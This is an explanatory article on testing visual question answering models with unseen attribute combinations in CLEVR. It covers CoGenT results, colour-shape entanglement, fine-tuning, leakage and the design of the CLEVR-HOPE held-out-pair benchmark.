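# Testing visual question answering models on unseen combinations of familiar attributes

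## Visual question answering, the CLEVR images and what systematicity means

Visual question answering (VQA) is a task in which an AI model receives an image and a question about it in ordinary language and has to return the right answer. For example, if the model is given a photograph of a kitchen with a red kettle and asked "What color is the kettle?", it should answer "red". Researchers have used the task for about a decade to test how well models connect words with the contents of a picture.

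Researchers want to know how visual question answering models handle familiar properties in unfamiliar combinations. A model's training images may include thousands of rubber cubes and metal cylinders but no rubber cylinders. If the model has learned "rubber" and "cylinder" separately, it should have little trouble with a rubber cylinder, but if it has in effect learned a list of objects, it will have no basis for an answer. Ordinary test questions don't distinguish well between these two cases, so researchers withhold chosen combinations from training and then ask about them. Much of this work uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn scenes of coloured blocks.

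### From an image and a question to an answer

Most VQA models share a layout, described in the survey *Visual question answering* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025). A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language encoder does the same with the question, a fusion step combines the two, and an answer decoder turns the result into an answer. The decoder could produce free text, but many models choose from a fixed list of answers instead. *VQA* (2015), the paper that introduced the task, used the 1,000 most frequent answers in its data as the list. The model assigns each entry a probability and returns the most likely one. The list covered 82.67% of the answers in the data, so the model could not produce the remaining sixth or so, however well it interpreted the image.

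A model can also score well by guessing from a fixed list of answers. If someone asks what colour a banana is, "yellow" is a good guess without looking. *VQA* reports that answering "yes" to every question scored 29.66%. A neural network given only the question reached 50.39%, and adding the image raised this only to 57.75%. A respectable score on photographs was therefore weak evidence that a model had used the photograph, let alone that it had combined properties it found there.

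### A world of 96 objects

Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, set out to remove that ambiguity by building a very small world and controlling all of it. Every object in it has four attribute types, meaning kinds of property, and each type has a short list of attribute values:

| Attribute type | Attribute values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Size | small, large | 2 |
| Colour | gray, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan, yellow | 8 |
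| Material | rubber (matte), metal (shiny) | 2 |
| Shape | cube, sphere, cylinder | 3 |

Any size, colour, material and shape can be combined, so there are 2 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 96 kinds of object. A phrase that names only two of these attributes fits several kinds. "Rubber cylinder" fits 2 × 8 = 16, because it leaves size and colour open, while "cyan cylinder" fits 2 × 2 = 4, because it leaves size and material open.

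Perez, de Vries and colleagues (2017) report in *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* that CLEVR questions have 28 possible answers, each a single word. These are "yes" and "no", the whole numbers from zero to ten, and the fifteen attribute values in the table. Accuracy on CLEVR is the percentage of questions for which a model picks the right answer.

Each CLEVR image starts as a randomly generated scene description, which Johnson and colleagues call a scene graph. It lists three to ten objects with their size, colour, material, shape and position on the ground, and records whether each object is left of, right of, in front of or behind each of the others. The objects are placed so that none intersect and each is at least partly visible. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then renders the scene with small random shifts of the camera and lights. The published dataset has 100,000 images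 and just under a million questions.

### Questions as small programs

The scene description also supplies the questions and correct answers, so no one has to label the images by hand. Each English question has a corresponding short program, built from a small set of functions. A filter function keeps the objects that have a given attribute value. A relate function returns every object on a given side of another object. A count function returns the size of a set, and a query function returns one attribute of one object. Running the program on the scene description gives the answer.

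Johnson and colleagues work through the question "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" for a scene with three objects: a small brown cube at the front, a gray cylinder, and a large brown cube at the back.

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | all three objects |
| 2 | filter shape: cylinder | the gray cylinder |
| 3 | unique | the gray cylinder, now as a single object |
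| 4 | relate: behind | the large brown cube |
| 5 | filter shape: cube | the large brown cube |
| 6 | unique | the large brown cube, now as a single object |
| 7 | query color | brown |

The "unique" steps check that the set contains exactly one object. If it held two cylinders, "the cylinder" would be ambiguous, and the generator would discard the question as ill-posed. If the chain ended with a count after step 5, the question would become "How many cubes are behind the cylinder?" and the answer would be "1". An object counts as "behind" another if it lies further along the camera's line of sight, projected onto the ground.

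In the same example, both cubes are brown, so a model that ignored the cylinder and answered "What color is the cube?" would also be right. Johnson and colleagues use the term "effective question" for the shortest program that still yields the correct answer. The models they tested made more errors as the effective question grew longer, but showed no such trend with the length of the full question. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that a model carried out every step the question describes, whether that step is finding the right cylinder or combining two attributes.

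The wording of CLEVR's questions comes from 90 question families. Each family pairs a program that has gaps in it with, on average, four English sentences that have matching gaps. The generator picks a family, fills the gaps with attribute values that make sense for the scene, runs the program and writes out the sentence. It then discards some questions so that the possible answers within a family come up about equally often, which makes it harder for models to score well by guessing common answers without looking at the image. Models that never saw the image scored about 12.5% on colour questions and 33.3% on shape questions, the same as random guessing among eight colours or three shapes. The balancing worked less well for yes-or-no questions about whether an object exists. A question-only model still got about 60% of these right, perhaps because longer descriptions such as "large red cube"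 more often match nothing.

### What the experimenter knows about the training data

Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines training as the process of finding the best values for a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The training set is the collection of examples used to adjust them. The test set is a separate collection, kept back to measure how well the trained model performs. Pretraining is an earlier round of training on a large, general body of data. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a pretrained model to a particular task. A random seed is the starting number for the random choices made during training.

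CLEVR's standard test set contains new pictures but no new kinds of object. Perez and colleagues reached 97.6% on it in 2017, against 92.6% for people, and *Measuring CLEVRness* (2022) mentions models with near-perfect scores. These scores are weak evidence that models can handle new combinations, because a model could memorise all 96 kinds of object as separate items and still do well. The 70,000 training images hold at least three objects each, which makes at least 210,000 objects, or more than 2,000 on average for each kind.

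To find out, experimenters remove a combination from training and test on it afterwards, which is much easier with synthetic images than with photographs. Nobody can search millions of web pictures and be sure that none shows a purple rubber ball. With CLEVR, experimenters have the full description of every scene and the program behind every question, so they can delete each one that involves the combination. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, say that most work on new combinations of object properties relies on synthetic images because it needs this precise control. They also used synthetic images for their own tests. One of their worlds has 192 combinations of shape, size and material, and they reserved 20% of these for testing.

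The deletion must leave every attribute value somewhere in the training set. If all cylinders were removed, not just the rubber ones, the test would measure how a model handles an unknown shape, which is a different and much harder problem. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, avoids this by including every value in at least one training combination. Below, a held-out pair means two attribute values that each occur in training but never together on one object.

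Controlling the training set doesn't control everything that shaped the model, because few VQA models are trained entirely from scratch. In 2016, Johnson and colleagues took their image features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The central experiments on held-out pairs have the same weakness. In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA* (2023), Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues worked mainly with LXMERT, a model that relies on a pretrained object detector. They acknowledge that the detector may already encode some information about attributes such as shape, and that LXMERT's own pretraining on images and text may have included the combination they withheld. They ruled out the second possibility by also training LXMERT from scratch, but both versions used the pretrained detector.

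Experiments also need to control for chance. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that the random seed fixes, among other things, a network's starting parameter values and the order in which it processes its examples. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that neither of these affected accuracy on test examples like those in training, but both had a large effect on unlike examples. There, the accuracy of many models shifted by at least 10%, and in the most extreme case by more than 90%. A single training run is therefore a poor guide to how a model handles held-out pairs. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues trained with three seeds for each pair, which is better than one but still few.

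This control makes the images less realistic. *COGITAO* (2025), which uses even plainer images of objects on a grid, defends this simplicity by arguing that visual complexity distracts from the question of how models combine what they know. Kapl and colleagues are more cautious, pointing to methods that did well on simple synthetic scenes but much worse on scenes with complex textures. Johnson and colleagues did not intend CLEVR to be used as the only test, because a program hand-written for its scenes might score very well and be useless elsewhere.

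### Systematicity and productivity

The idea behind held-out pairs predates the models. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that people's ability to understand some sentences is tied to their ability to understand certain others, and they called this systematicity. Any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They contrast this with learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A person could memorise the entry about Granny's cat being on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, since each entry is a separate item.

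Fodor and Pylyshyn used this as evidence about how the mind represents sentences. If the mind builds its representations of the two sentences from the same parts, the abilities should come together, which would be hard to explain if each representation had no internal structure. They thought connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks, had no such parts, so they concluded that the mind cannot be a network of that kind. Whether or not they were right about the mind, researchers can test whether any trained network can combine familiar parts in new ways, as a speaker can, or has only memorized particular combinations, like someone with a phrase book.

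They also observe that systematicity does not extend to vocabulary. Someone can know the word "cat" without ever having come across "deciduous conifer". The rule for held-out pairs is based on the same distinction, since the model can learn each word and each property and is tested only on their combination.

Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, turned the idea into a procedure for testing neural networks on plausible combinations of two words that each occur in training but never together. Their example, which is close to CLEVR, is that someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". Berlot-Attwell and colleagues apply this to images. They say that a model trained without any rubber sphere, in the images or in the questions, composes systematically if it performs well on test data that include one. Researchers disagree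 about how well it must perform and what its performance should be compared with. The CLEVR paper already contained a similar test, later known as CLEVR-CoGenT, in which cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and testing.

Productivity, unlike systematicity, concerns length and depth, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve building new wholes from known parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe productivity as the capacity to form and understand an unlimited number of sentences by finite means. They preferred to argue from systematicity because a critic can always deny that a human capacity is really unlimited. Hupkes and colleagues test for productivity by training models on shorter sequences and testing them on longer ones.

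A productivity test on CLEVR would train a model on questions with short programs and then test it on questions with long ones, using objects of every kind. A systematicity test can keep the questions as short as "Are any rubber cylinders visible?" and change only which attribute values occur together. Long questions can also be hard for reasons other than productivity. The model of Perez and colleagues got about 1.5% of questions wrong when the program had ten steps or fewer and about 5.5% wrong when it had seventeen or more. Its training set also included long programs, so those errors are weak evidence about productivity, and they don't measure how the model handles held-out pairs.

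## The first held-out colour and shape test: CLEVR-CoGenT

Johnson and colleagues included CLEVR-CoGenT, the CLEVR Compositional Generalization Test, in the CLEVR paper. It uses two extra versions of CLEVR, conditions A and B, which differ only in the colours that cubes and cylinders can have.

| Shape | Colours in condition A | Colours in condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Cube | gray, blue, brown, yellow | red, green, purple, cyan |
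| Cylinder | red, green, purple, cyan | gray, blue, brown, yellow |
| Sphere | all eight | all eight |

A model trains only on condition A and then answers questions about new images from both conditions. Condition A contains 16 of the 24 combinations of colour and shape. The other eight, such as the red cube and the gray cylinder, are held-out pairs. If size and material are also counted, the model sees 64 of CLEVR's 96 kinds of object during training.

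The spheres are a control, because their colours are the same in both conditions. If accuracy on spheres also fell, something other than the new combinations would have to be the cause. Because condition B includes spheres, its overall score mixes new combinations with familiar ones. About a third of its objects are spheres if the three shapes are equally common.

Marois, Jayram and colleagues (2018), in *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant*, found evidence that condition B is not inherently harder than condition A. They tested S-MAC, a simplified version of MAC, a network that answers a question in a series of steps, each attending to part of the question and part of the image. After training on ordinary CLEVR, which has all 24 combinations, S-MAC scored 95.5% on condition A and 95.6% on condition B. After training on condition A alone, it scored 95.9% and 78.7%. Condition A has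 as many training images (70,000) and questions (about 700,000) as CLEVR, so the loss of 17 points must come from the combinations missing from training, not from the amount of data.

### Colour and material questions in 2016

The strongest model in the 2016 tests was an attention baseline, CNN+LSTM+SA. A convolutional network (CNN) turns the image into a grid of features, an LSTM reads the question word by word, and spatial attention (SA) gives more weight to the parts of the image relevant to the question. The model's accuracy on the colour of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% in condition A to 51% in condition B. Its accuracy on their material fell only from 90% to 81%, and the other models showed no gap on material. Each model was about as accurate in condition B as in condition A on the colour of spheres.

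The material questions also concern objects the model has never seen, such as red metal cubes. Johnson and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in accuracy on these questions to the training data, which included metal cubes and red metal objects. The model had therefore been trained on metal with the shape and metal with the colour, but not on all three together. The answer to a colour question, however, is itself half of the held-out pair of colour and shape.

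The CLEVR paper concludes that models learn strong biases about the colours of objects and cannot overcome them. That is a little too strong for the attention baseline, which scored 51% on these questions in condition B. A model that gave cubes and cylinders only the colours it had seen on them would get every question wrong, because the palettes don't overlap, so the baseline often named a colour it had never seen on that shape.

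### Better models, similar losses

Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017), in *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, tested a more structured model. A program generator translates each question into a program like the ones behind CLEVR's questions, and an execution engine assembles a matching network with one small neural module for each function. The model scored 96.6% on condition A and 73.7% on condition B, although its programs filter by colour and shape in separate steps, which might have been expected to help with CoGenT. On questions about an object's shape or colour, it did no better than the attention baseline.

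Two other models soon did better still on condition A. *FiLM* (2017) tested the model that Perez and colleagues had used to reach 97.6% on CLEVR. This model uses the question to scale and shift the features inside an image network, and has no modules. Mascharka, Tran and colleagues returned to modules with TbD-net in *Transparency by Design* (2018). Most of TbD-net's modules pass on an attention mask, a map of the parts of the image that the module has selected, so a researcher can look at each step.

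The table gives accuracy in percent, first after training on condition A and then after fine-tuning on a small sample from condition B.

| Model | A | B | A after fine-tuning | B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, question only | 55.2 | 50.9 | 51.5 | 54.9 |
| Attention baseline, improved version | 80.3 | 68.7 | 75.7 | 75.8 |
| Program-based model (2017) | 96.6 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 92.7 |
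| FiLM | 98.3 | 75.6 | 80.8 | 96.9 |
| TbD-net | 98.8 | 75.4 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| S-MAC | 95.9 | 78.7 | 91.2 | 94.6 |
| MAC | 96.9 | 79.5 | 92.1 | 95.6 |

TbD-net scored 18.5 points higher than the attention baseline on condition A, but only 6.7 points higher on condition B. Small differences on condition B probably mean little. The public test sets come without answers and condition B has no training set, so some groups divided up condition B's validation set instead. Marois and colleagues found that different papers had probably used different test sets, and that some didn't specify which.

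The model in the first row never sees the images, yet it still lost 4.3 points. It had presumably learned which answers go with which shape. A guess at a cube's colour based on condition A's palette has a one in four chance of being right in condition A but is always wrong in condition B. Some of the loss in the other models may also come from such guessing rather than from a failure to recognise the objects.

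### What fine-tuning restored and what it cost

For the last two columns, the researchers trained the models further on about 30,000 questions from condition B, roughly 4% of the number used in the original training. This raised the program-based model's score on condition B by 19 points and FiLM's by 21. Johnson and colleagues found in 2017 that their model could learn the new combinations from as few as 10,000 questions on about 1,000 images.

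After fine-tuning, the program-based model's accuracy on condition A fell from 96.6% to 76.1%, and its scores on the two conditions nearly swapped. It seems to have exchanged one set of associations for another, since a model that had learned to treat colour and shape separately should have done well in both conditions. FiLM suffered a similar loss. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, in which later training erases earlier learning. Johnson and colleagues thought fine-tuning on both conditions together would probably reduce the problem.

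TbD-net is the exception, with over 96% in both conditions after fine-tuning, and the MAC models lost only about five points on condition A. That loss may not come entirely from forgetting colour combinations. When Marois and colleagues took an S-MAC trained on all of CLEVR and fine-tuned it on condition B, its accuracy on condition B itself fell from 95.6% to 93.0%. Scores on condition B after fine-tuning no longer measure systematicity, because the model has by then seen the pairs.

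### Shape recognition depended on colour

Mascharka and colleagues then looked for the cause of TbD-net's drop in accuracy. They measured how accurately the model identified objects' shapes and, separately, their colours, for each condition's combinations of colour and shape.

| Probability of a correct identification | Combinations of A | Combinations of B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, before fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.22 |
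| Colour, before fine-tuning | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Shape, after fine-tuning | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Colour, after fine-tuning | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Before fine-tuning, TbD-net could recognise most colours on any shape, but it could recognise shapes only in the colours it had seen on them. This is entanglement, in which a model's recognition of one attribute depends on the value of another, and here it ran in only one direction. The figure of 0.22 is below the one third that blind guessing would score in a plain choice among three shapes, so the colours were probably leading the model to the wrong shape rather than just leaving it unsure.

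One of their images shows how this happens. When asked to pick out the cubes, the model found the gray and blue ones, missed a cyan cube and partly attended to a brown cylinder. When asked to pick out the brown objects, it found the brown cylinder, although it had seen brown only on cubes and spheres in training.

Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the difference between the conditions, but partly by lowering shape recognition on condition A's combinations from 0.90 to 0.77. This drop is barely visible in the overall score of 96.9% on that condition.

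MAC made the same kind of mistake. Marois and colleagues describe a question about the shape of a gray cylinder. The model attended to the right object, apparently by using the word "gray", but answered "cube". The gray objects in its training images had been cubes or spheres. In *Neural-Symbolic VQA*, Yi, Wu and colleagues (2018) tested a system that recognises objects with neural networks but reasons with ordinary program code, which can't have biases about colour. Its accuracy still fell from 99.8% to 63.9%. They concluded that the recogniser had learned to classify shape by colour, and trained a separate shape network on greyscale images to check.

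These findings don't fit well with the 2016 results, in which accuracy fell most on colour questions. Part of the explanation may be that a colour question often depends on recognising a shape first. To say what colour the cube is, a model has to find the cube, so a model that overlooks cyan cubes will fail even if it recognises cyan. But questions about a cube's material require the same search, and the attention baseline lost only nine points on those. Its recognition of colour probably did depend on shape, while TbD-net's mostly did not. Models trained on the same images can evidently entangle colour and shape in different ways.

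### Whether the training images settle what "red" means

In 2017, Johnson and colleagues suggested that the training data was partly to blame. They argued that training without red cubes doesn't reward a model for learning that "red" refers to a colour and not to a shape. If they are right, a model could fit condition A perfectly and still have learned the wrong meanings for the words.

As stated, the argument doesn't quite work for "red". Cylinders in condition A can also be green, purple or cyan, so a model that treated "red" as meaning "cylinder" would constantly make mistakes in training. Some spheres are red too, which makes this reading even less tenable. The model has to use the actual colour to answer the training questions. The only ambiguity left in the images is whether "red" also applies to cubes of that colour.

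The argument is much stronger for "cube". No colour in condition A appears on both cubes and cylinders, so once a model has recognised that an object isn't a sphere, the colour alone reveals the shape. At least two rules then fit every training image:

- A cube is an object with flat, square faces.
- A cube is any object that isn't a sphere and is gray, blue, brown or yellow.

In condition B, the second rule gets every cube and every cylinder wrong. Training accuracy gives a model no reason to prefer the first.

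The spheres therefore help with colour words far more than with shape words. Each colour appears on spheres and on one other shape, so a model has to recognise it on two shapes. Nothing similar forces a model to tell cubes from cylinders of the same colour. Mascharka and colleagues found this pattern in TbD-net, and Marois and colleagues also suggest that the spheres may be why MAC handled colours better than shapes. Researchers could test this directly by retraining the models without spheres and checking whether colour recognition collapses too.

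*FiLM* goes further and argues that a model learns that cubes are not cyan because this helps to lower the training loss, the measure of error that training is meant to minimise. On this account, the training data encourage a habit that will fail on cyan cubes, in addition to offering no support for the right rule.

CoGenT may make models look less systematic than they would if only one pair were missing. In condition A, a model can infer shape from colour, a simple rule that works for every cube and cylinder. Whichever pair is missing, a rule such as "red, except on cubes" will also fit the training data, so every test of this kind seems to leave the meaning of some word open. Systematicity seems to consist partly in not adopting such rules, but an exception for one combination is contrived and therefore less tempting than inferring shape from colour.

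### One split and unfiltered questions

CoGenT can't settle that, because it has only one training set, which withholds all eight pairs at once. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues list this among its limits, along with its coverage of only colour and shape. Its results don't show whether a model would have the same trouble with, say, material and shape.

They also point out that CoGenT changes the images but not the training questions, so a model that never sees a cyan cube may still read the words "cyan cube" many times. This is a form of leakage, meaning exposure to a supposedly unseen combination through question text, pretraining data or a pretrained component. Their own dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, removes each held-out pair from both the questions and the images.

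Leakage through the question text could make the test too easy, but it could also hurt a model's performance. In condition A, the right answer to "How many cyan cubes are there?" is always zero, so a model trained on such questions becomes familiar with the phrase "cyan cubes" while learning that it describes nothing.

An experiment in *FiLM* suggests that this harm may be real. For each question, FiLM computes a set of numbers that scale and shift the image features. The researchers replaced the numbers for "How many cyan cubes are there?" with those for the same question about cyan spheres, plus those for brown cubes, minus those for brown spheres. All three kinds of object occur in condition A. The method applied to only a third of the questions in condition B, but it raised accuracy on those from 71.5% to 80.7% without further training. Overall accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.8%. Since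 the image network had not changed, some of the original errors must have come from how the model handled the question.

### Scores since 2022

The models above date from 2016 to 2018, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later work has raised accuracy on condition B considerably, though partly by training on the missing combinations.

Akyürek and Andreas (2022), in *Compositionality as Lexical Symmetry*, began with a transformer, a network in which each part of the input can draw on every other part. The model used no pretrained image features and scored 73.3% on condition B. They then created extra training examples by swapping two words of the same type, such as "yellow" and "green", throughout an example, along with the matching parts of the encoded image. This raised accuracy to 85.9%, with the largest gain on questions about an object's attributes, from 64.4% to 85.2%.

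But the exchange can turn a yellow cube into a green one, and green cubes are a held-out pair, so the model has already met that combination in some form. The higher score is therefore weak evidence of systematicity, but it supports the view that condition A fails to show models that any colour can go with any shape.

In *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a score of 88.2%, the highest in their own comparison. Their method, DEAL, trains the network to keep the features of one concept stable when others change. It also replaces some of the features of one example with those of another and requires the output to change in proportion. This again exposes the model to new combinations in training, but as features rather than images.

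| Model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| MDETR | 99.8 | 76.7 |
| ViLT | 98.2 | 83.3 |
| LXMERT | 99.1 | 86.7 |
| DEAL without its two additions | 98.2 | 84.3 |
| DEAL | 99.2 | 88.2 |

MDETR, ViLT and LXMERT were pretrained on large collections of images and text. MDETR did little better on CoGenT than the 2017 models, so pretraining doesn't guarantee a good result. For comparison, TMN-Tree, a later module network, scored 80.1%.

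The fourth row matters most for judging DEAL, because it shows that the same network scored 84.3% without either addition. That is 11 points more than the plain transformer of Akyürek and Andreas, whereas the two additions contributed only 3.9 points. Du and colleagues list DEAL as a method that needs no additional help, but it relies on a pretrained object detector and a pretrained language model. The training data for either may have included red cubes or gray cylinders, which would also be leakage. The two networks differ in other ways too, so it is unclear how much of the 11-point gap comes from pretraining.

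CoGenT is still used to test models on new combinations. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images and text, describes it as a controlled test of systematic generalisation. Other researchers have moved to different scenes. Kapl and colleagues, for example, ran their question-answering tests on the synthetic datasets CLEVRTex, Super-CLEVR and MOVi-C. The specialised models haven't solved CoGenT, and even DEAL loses 11 points between the conditions. Du and colleagues report that DEAL is particularly weak on counting and on questions that take several steps. Their comparison doesn't include the large general-purpose models of 2026.

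## How CLEVR-HOPE withholds one pair of attributes at a time

CoGenT withholds eight combinations of colour and shape at once, so its scores don't show how a model would perform if only one were missing. To measure that, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues built CLEVR-HOPE, short for CLEVR Held-Out Pair Evaluation. It contains 29 datasets, each with a different held-out pair, a training set and four test sets. Researchers have to train a new model for every pair, which takes a lot of computing, but they know which combination they withheld from each model.

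### Training without rubber cylinders

In the dataset for "rubber cylinder", no training image contains a rubber cylinder and no training question mentions one. The training set has about 62,000 images with nine questions each, or roughly 560,000 image-question pairs. CLEVR's training set is only a little larger.

CLEVR's questions use synonyms, such as "matte" for "rubber", "shiny" for "metal" and "ball" for "sphere". If the withheld pair is rubber and cylinder, questions about "the matte cylinder" must therefore be removed too. The program behind each question helps identify them, because it filters by the same material and shape whichever synonym the question uses.

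Both attributes in the withheld pair stay common in training. The training images still include rubber cubes, rubber spheres and metal cylinders, and the training questions still refer to them. Training keeps 80 of CLEVR's 96 kinds of object, compared with 64 in CoGenT.

Withholding a single pair can still leave an easy rule in the data. If the held-out pair is "rubber cylinder", every cylinder left in training is metal, because CLEVR has only two materials. A model that learned "cylinders are metal" would never be wrong in training, much as a model could infer shape from colour in CoGenT. If the held-out pair is "cyan cylinder", the remaining cylinders come in seven colours, so no such rule is available.

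Kapl and colleagues withheld whole objects instead of pairs. They can test one trained model on all of these objects, but every pair of attributes in a withheld object may still occur in training. For example, a model might be trained on many large rubber cylinders but no small ones. To withhold the pair "rubber" and "cylinder", CLEVR-HOPE removes rubber cylinders of every size and colour.

### Complex and minimal tests

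Two of the four test sets are seen-pair tests, which contain only combinations present in training. The other two are unseen-pair tests, which are about the held-out pair. The paper calls these two kinds in-distribution (IID) and out-of-distribution (OOD). Each kind has a complex version, with scenes and questions like CLEVR's, and a minimal version, with one object and a simple question.

| Set | Images | Questions | Example | Answer |
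|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 62,000 | 560,000 | The shape of a blue metal object that matches a gray block in size | cylinder |
| Complex seen-pair test | 13,000 | 120,000 | "How many large red rubber objects are there?" | 0 |
| Complex unseen-pair test | 15,000 | 15,000 | Whether a large metal object and a small rubber cylinder have the same colour | yes |
| Minimal seen-pair test | 2,576 to 3,200 | 8,640 to 11,970 | "Are any rubber balls visible?" | yes |
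| Minimal unseen-pair test | 448 to 3,840 | 448 to 3,840 | "Are there any rubber cylinders?" | no |

The size of each minimal set depends on the held-out pair. The smallest unseen-pair test has 448 items, so five mistakes shift the score by about a percentage point.

The complex seen-pair test uses new images and questions of the same sort as the training data. In the complex unseen-pair test, every image contains at least one rubber cylinder and every question mentions one. The full version of the example in the table identifies the cylinder as the one to the right of a brown metal object. To answer as intended, a model has to find the brown object, look to its right, pick out the small rubber cylinder, find the large metal object and compare the two colours. A model that recognises the rubber cylinder could still answer wrongly because of a mistake at another step.

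### Minimal images in groups of four

The minimal tests remove those other steps. Every image shows a single object, and every question is about whether any object has a given pair of attribute values. The items in the unseen-pair test come in groups of four that share one question, such as "Are there any matte cylinders?"

| Object in the image | What differs from the rubber cylinder | Correct answer |
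|---|---|---|
| Rubber cylinder | nothing | yes |
| Metal cylinder | material | no |
| Rubber cube | shape | no |
| Metal cube | material and shape | no |

Within a group, the object's position, lighting, size and colour stay the same, and so does the wording of the question. These all vary at random between groups, as does the choice of a cube or a sphere as the other shape. A model that relied only on shape would wrongly answer "yes" for the metal cylinder, and one that relied only on material would do the same for the rubber cube. A model must use both attributes to get all four answers right, though one that always answers "no" gets three right.

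*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2020) recommends including contrasting examples of this kind in future datasets. These examples show whether a model's answer changes when the relevant fact in the image changes.

Every question in the minimal version names the unseen pair, but only one image in each group shows it. In the other three quarters of the items, the model has to apply an unfamiliar phrase to a familiar object. Only the complex version has the pair in both the question and the image every time, although Berlot-Attwell and colleagues describe their unseen-pair tests in general this way. On the minimal items, a model can fail to recognise a rubber cylinder or mistake something else for one, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors.

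The minimal seen-pair test uses the same method for the other combinations of material and shape, including rubber spheres, metal cylinders and metal cubes. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that the test leaves out other types of pairs, such as yellow cylinders.

Here, changing an attribute can produce the held-out pair. For example, if the held-out pair is "rubber cylinder", changing the material of a metal cylinder always produces it, because there are only two materials. The researchers delete these items, so some groups have only three images, and always answering "no" scores a little lower than on the unseen-pair test.

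### What the differences between scores isolate

The systematicity gap is accuracy on an unseen-pair test minus accuracy on the corresponding seen-pair test. If a model scores 95% on seen pairs and 80% on the unseen pair, its gap is −15 percentage points. Both accuracies are measured on the same trained model. By contrast, Teney and colleagues found that researchers using another benchmark routinely retrained their models before measuring accuracy on familiar data, and so compared two different models.

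On the minimal tests, the gap measures recognition alone, because there is no other object to confuse the model and no chain of steps to follow. Single-object images are unusual for a model whose training scenes all have at least three objects, but both minimal tests use them, so this probably has little effect on the difference between the two.

The complex tests add more objects and reasoning. A model with a small gap on the minimal tests and a large one on the complex tests would be able to recognise a rubber cylinder on its own, but not reliably find one among other objects or use it as a step towards an answer. Large gaps on both would suggest that the model has trouble recognising the combination even on its own.

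A model could also show a larger gap on the minimal tests, where it can't skip the pair. Johnson and colleagues found that a model can get some complex questions right without carrying out every step. In the example above, a model that ignored the word "matte" would still find the right object if only one small cylinder stood to the right of the brown one.

The complex gap may also reflect differences unrelated to novelty, since every question in the unseen-pair test names both a material and a shape, while many seen-pair questions don't.

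The scenes may also differ in how crowded they are, since a scene with more objects is more likely to contain a rubber cylinder. If scenes of three to ten objects are equally common before filtering, and the filter accepts or rejects whole scenes, images would average about 7.0 objects in the unseen-pair test and 5.6 in the seen-pair test. For "large rubber" the averages would be 6.8 and 5.1, and for "cyan cylinder" 7.2 and 6.3. Crowding could therefore widen the gap on the complex tests, and more so for some pairs than for others. The minimal tests avoid this problem, so they are a useful check on the complex ones.

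### The choice of 29 pairs

There are six ways to pair CLEVR's four attribute types. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues chose five pairs of values to hold out from each, except for size and material, which have only four combinations.

| Attribute types | Possible combinations | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Size and material | 4 | large rubber, small rubber, large metal, small metal |
| Material and shape | 6 | rubber cylinder, metal cylinder, rubber cube, metal cube, rubber sphere |
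| Size and shape | 6 | large cylinder, small cylinder, large cube, small cube, small sphere |
| Material and colour | 16 | cyan rubber, brown rubber, purple rubber, red metal, gray metal |
| Size and colour | 16 | large cyan, small brown, small purple, small red, large gray |
| Colour and shape | 24 | cyan cylinder, brown sphere, red cylinder, gray cube, purple sphere |

The number in the middle column is the attribute diversity of the pairs in that row.

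The researchers made this list by choosing five complete objects and splitting each into its six pairs of values. The objects are a large cyan rubber cylinder, a small brown rubber sphere, a small purple rubber sphere, a small red metal cylinder and a large gray metal cube.

Six pairs from each object would have given 30, but two of the objects are small rubber spheres, so "small rubber", "rubber sphere" and "small sphere" each appeared twice. "Rubber cube" and "small cube" replaced two of the duplicates. Nothing could replace the second "small rubber", because the list already had every combination of size and material.

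The researchers picked four of the objects at random, but they built the large cyan rubber cylinder from the attribute values that LXMERT handled worst. To find these values, they took a version of LXMERT trained to answer questions about photographs, but not trained on CLEVR, and tested it on CLEVR-PRELIM, a small set of questions about one attribute value at a time. Some were yes-or-no questions about a single object, such as whether any cyan objects are visible. Others were counting questions about five objects in fixed positions, zero to five of which had the value.

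LXMERT did poorly, scoring at most 49.1% on counting for any value. For each type, the researchers then chose the value on which the model did worst. They say they made this choice to study the effect of the amount of training data, presumably because a model has the most to learn about the values it handles worst.

The researchers saw no significant difference between the six pairs from this object and the other 23, although starting from weak values could have made the six unusually hard. They therefore report all 29 together.

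The list still covers some kinds of combination much better than others. It includes five of the six combinations of material and shape, but only five of the 24 combinations of colour and shape. No held-out pair includes blue, green or yellow.

### Why there is no validation set

CLEVR-HOPE deliberately has no validation set, which many datasets include so that researchers can choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the size of each learning step. If researchers could try out settings on an unseen pair such as rubber cylinders, they would keep the ones that worked best for that pair. The test would then no longer measure how a model handles a combination it hadn't been prepared for.

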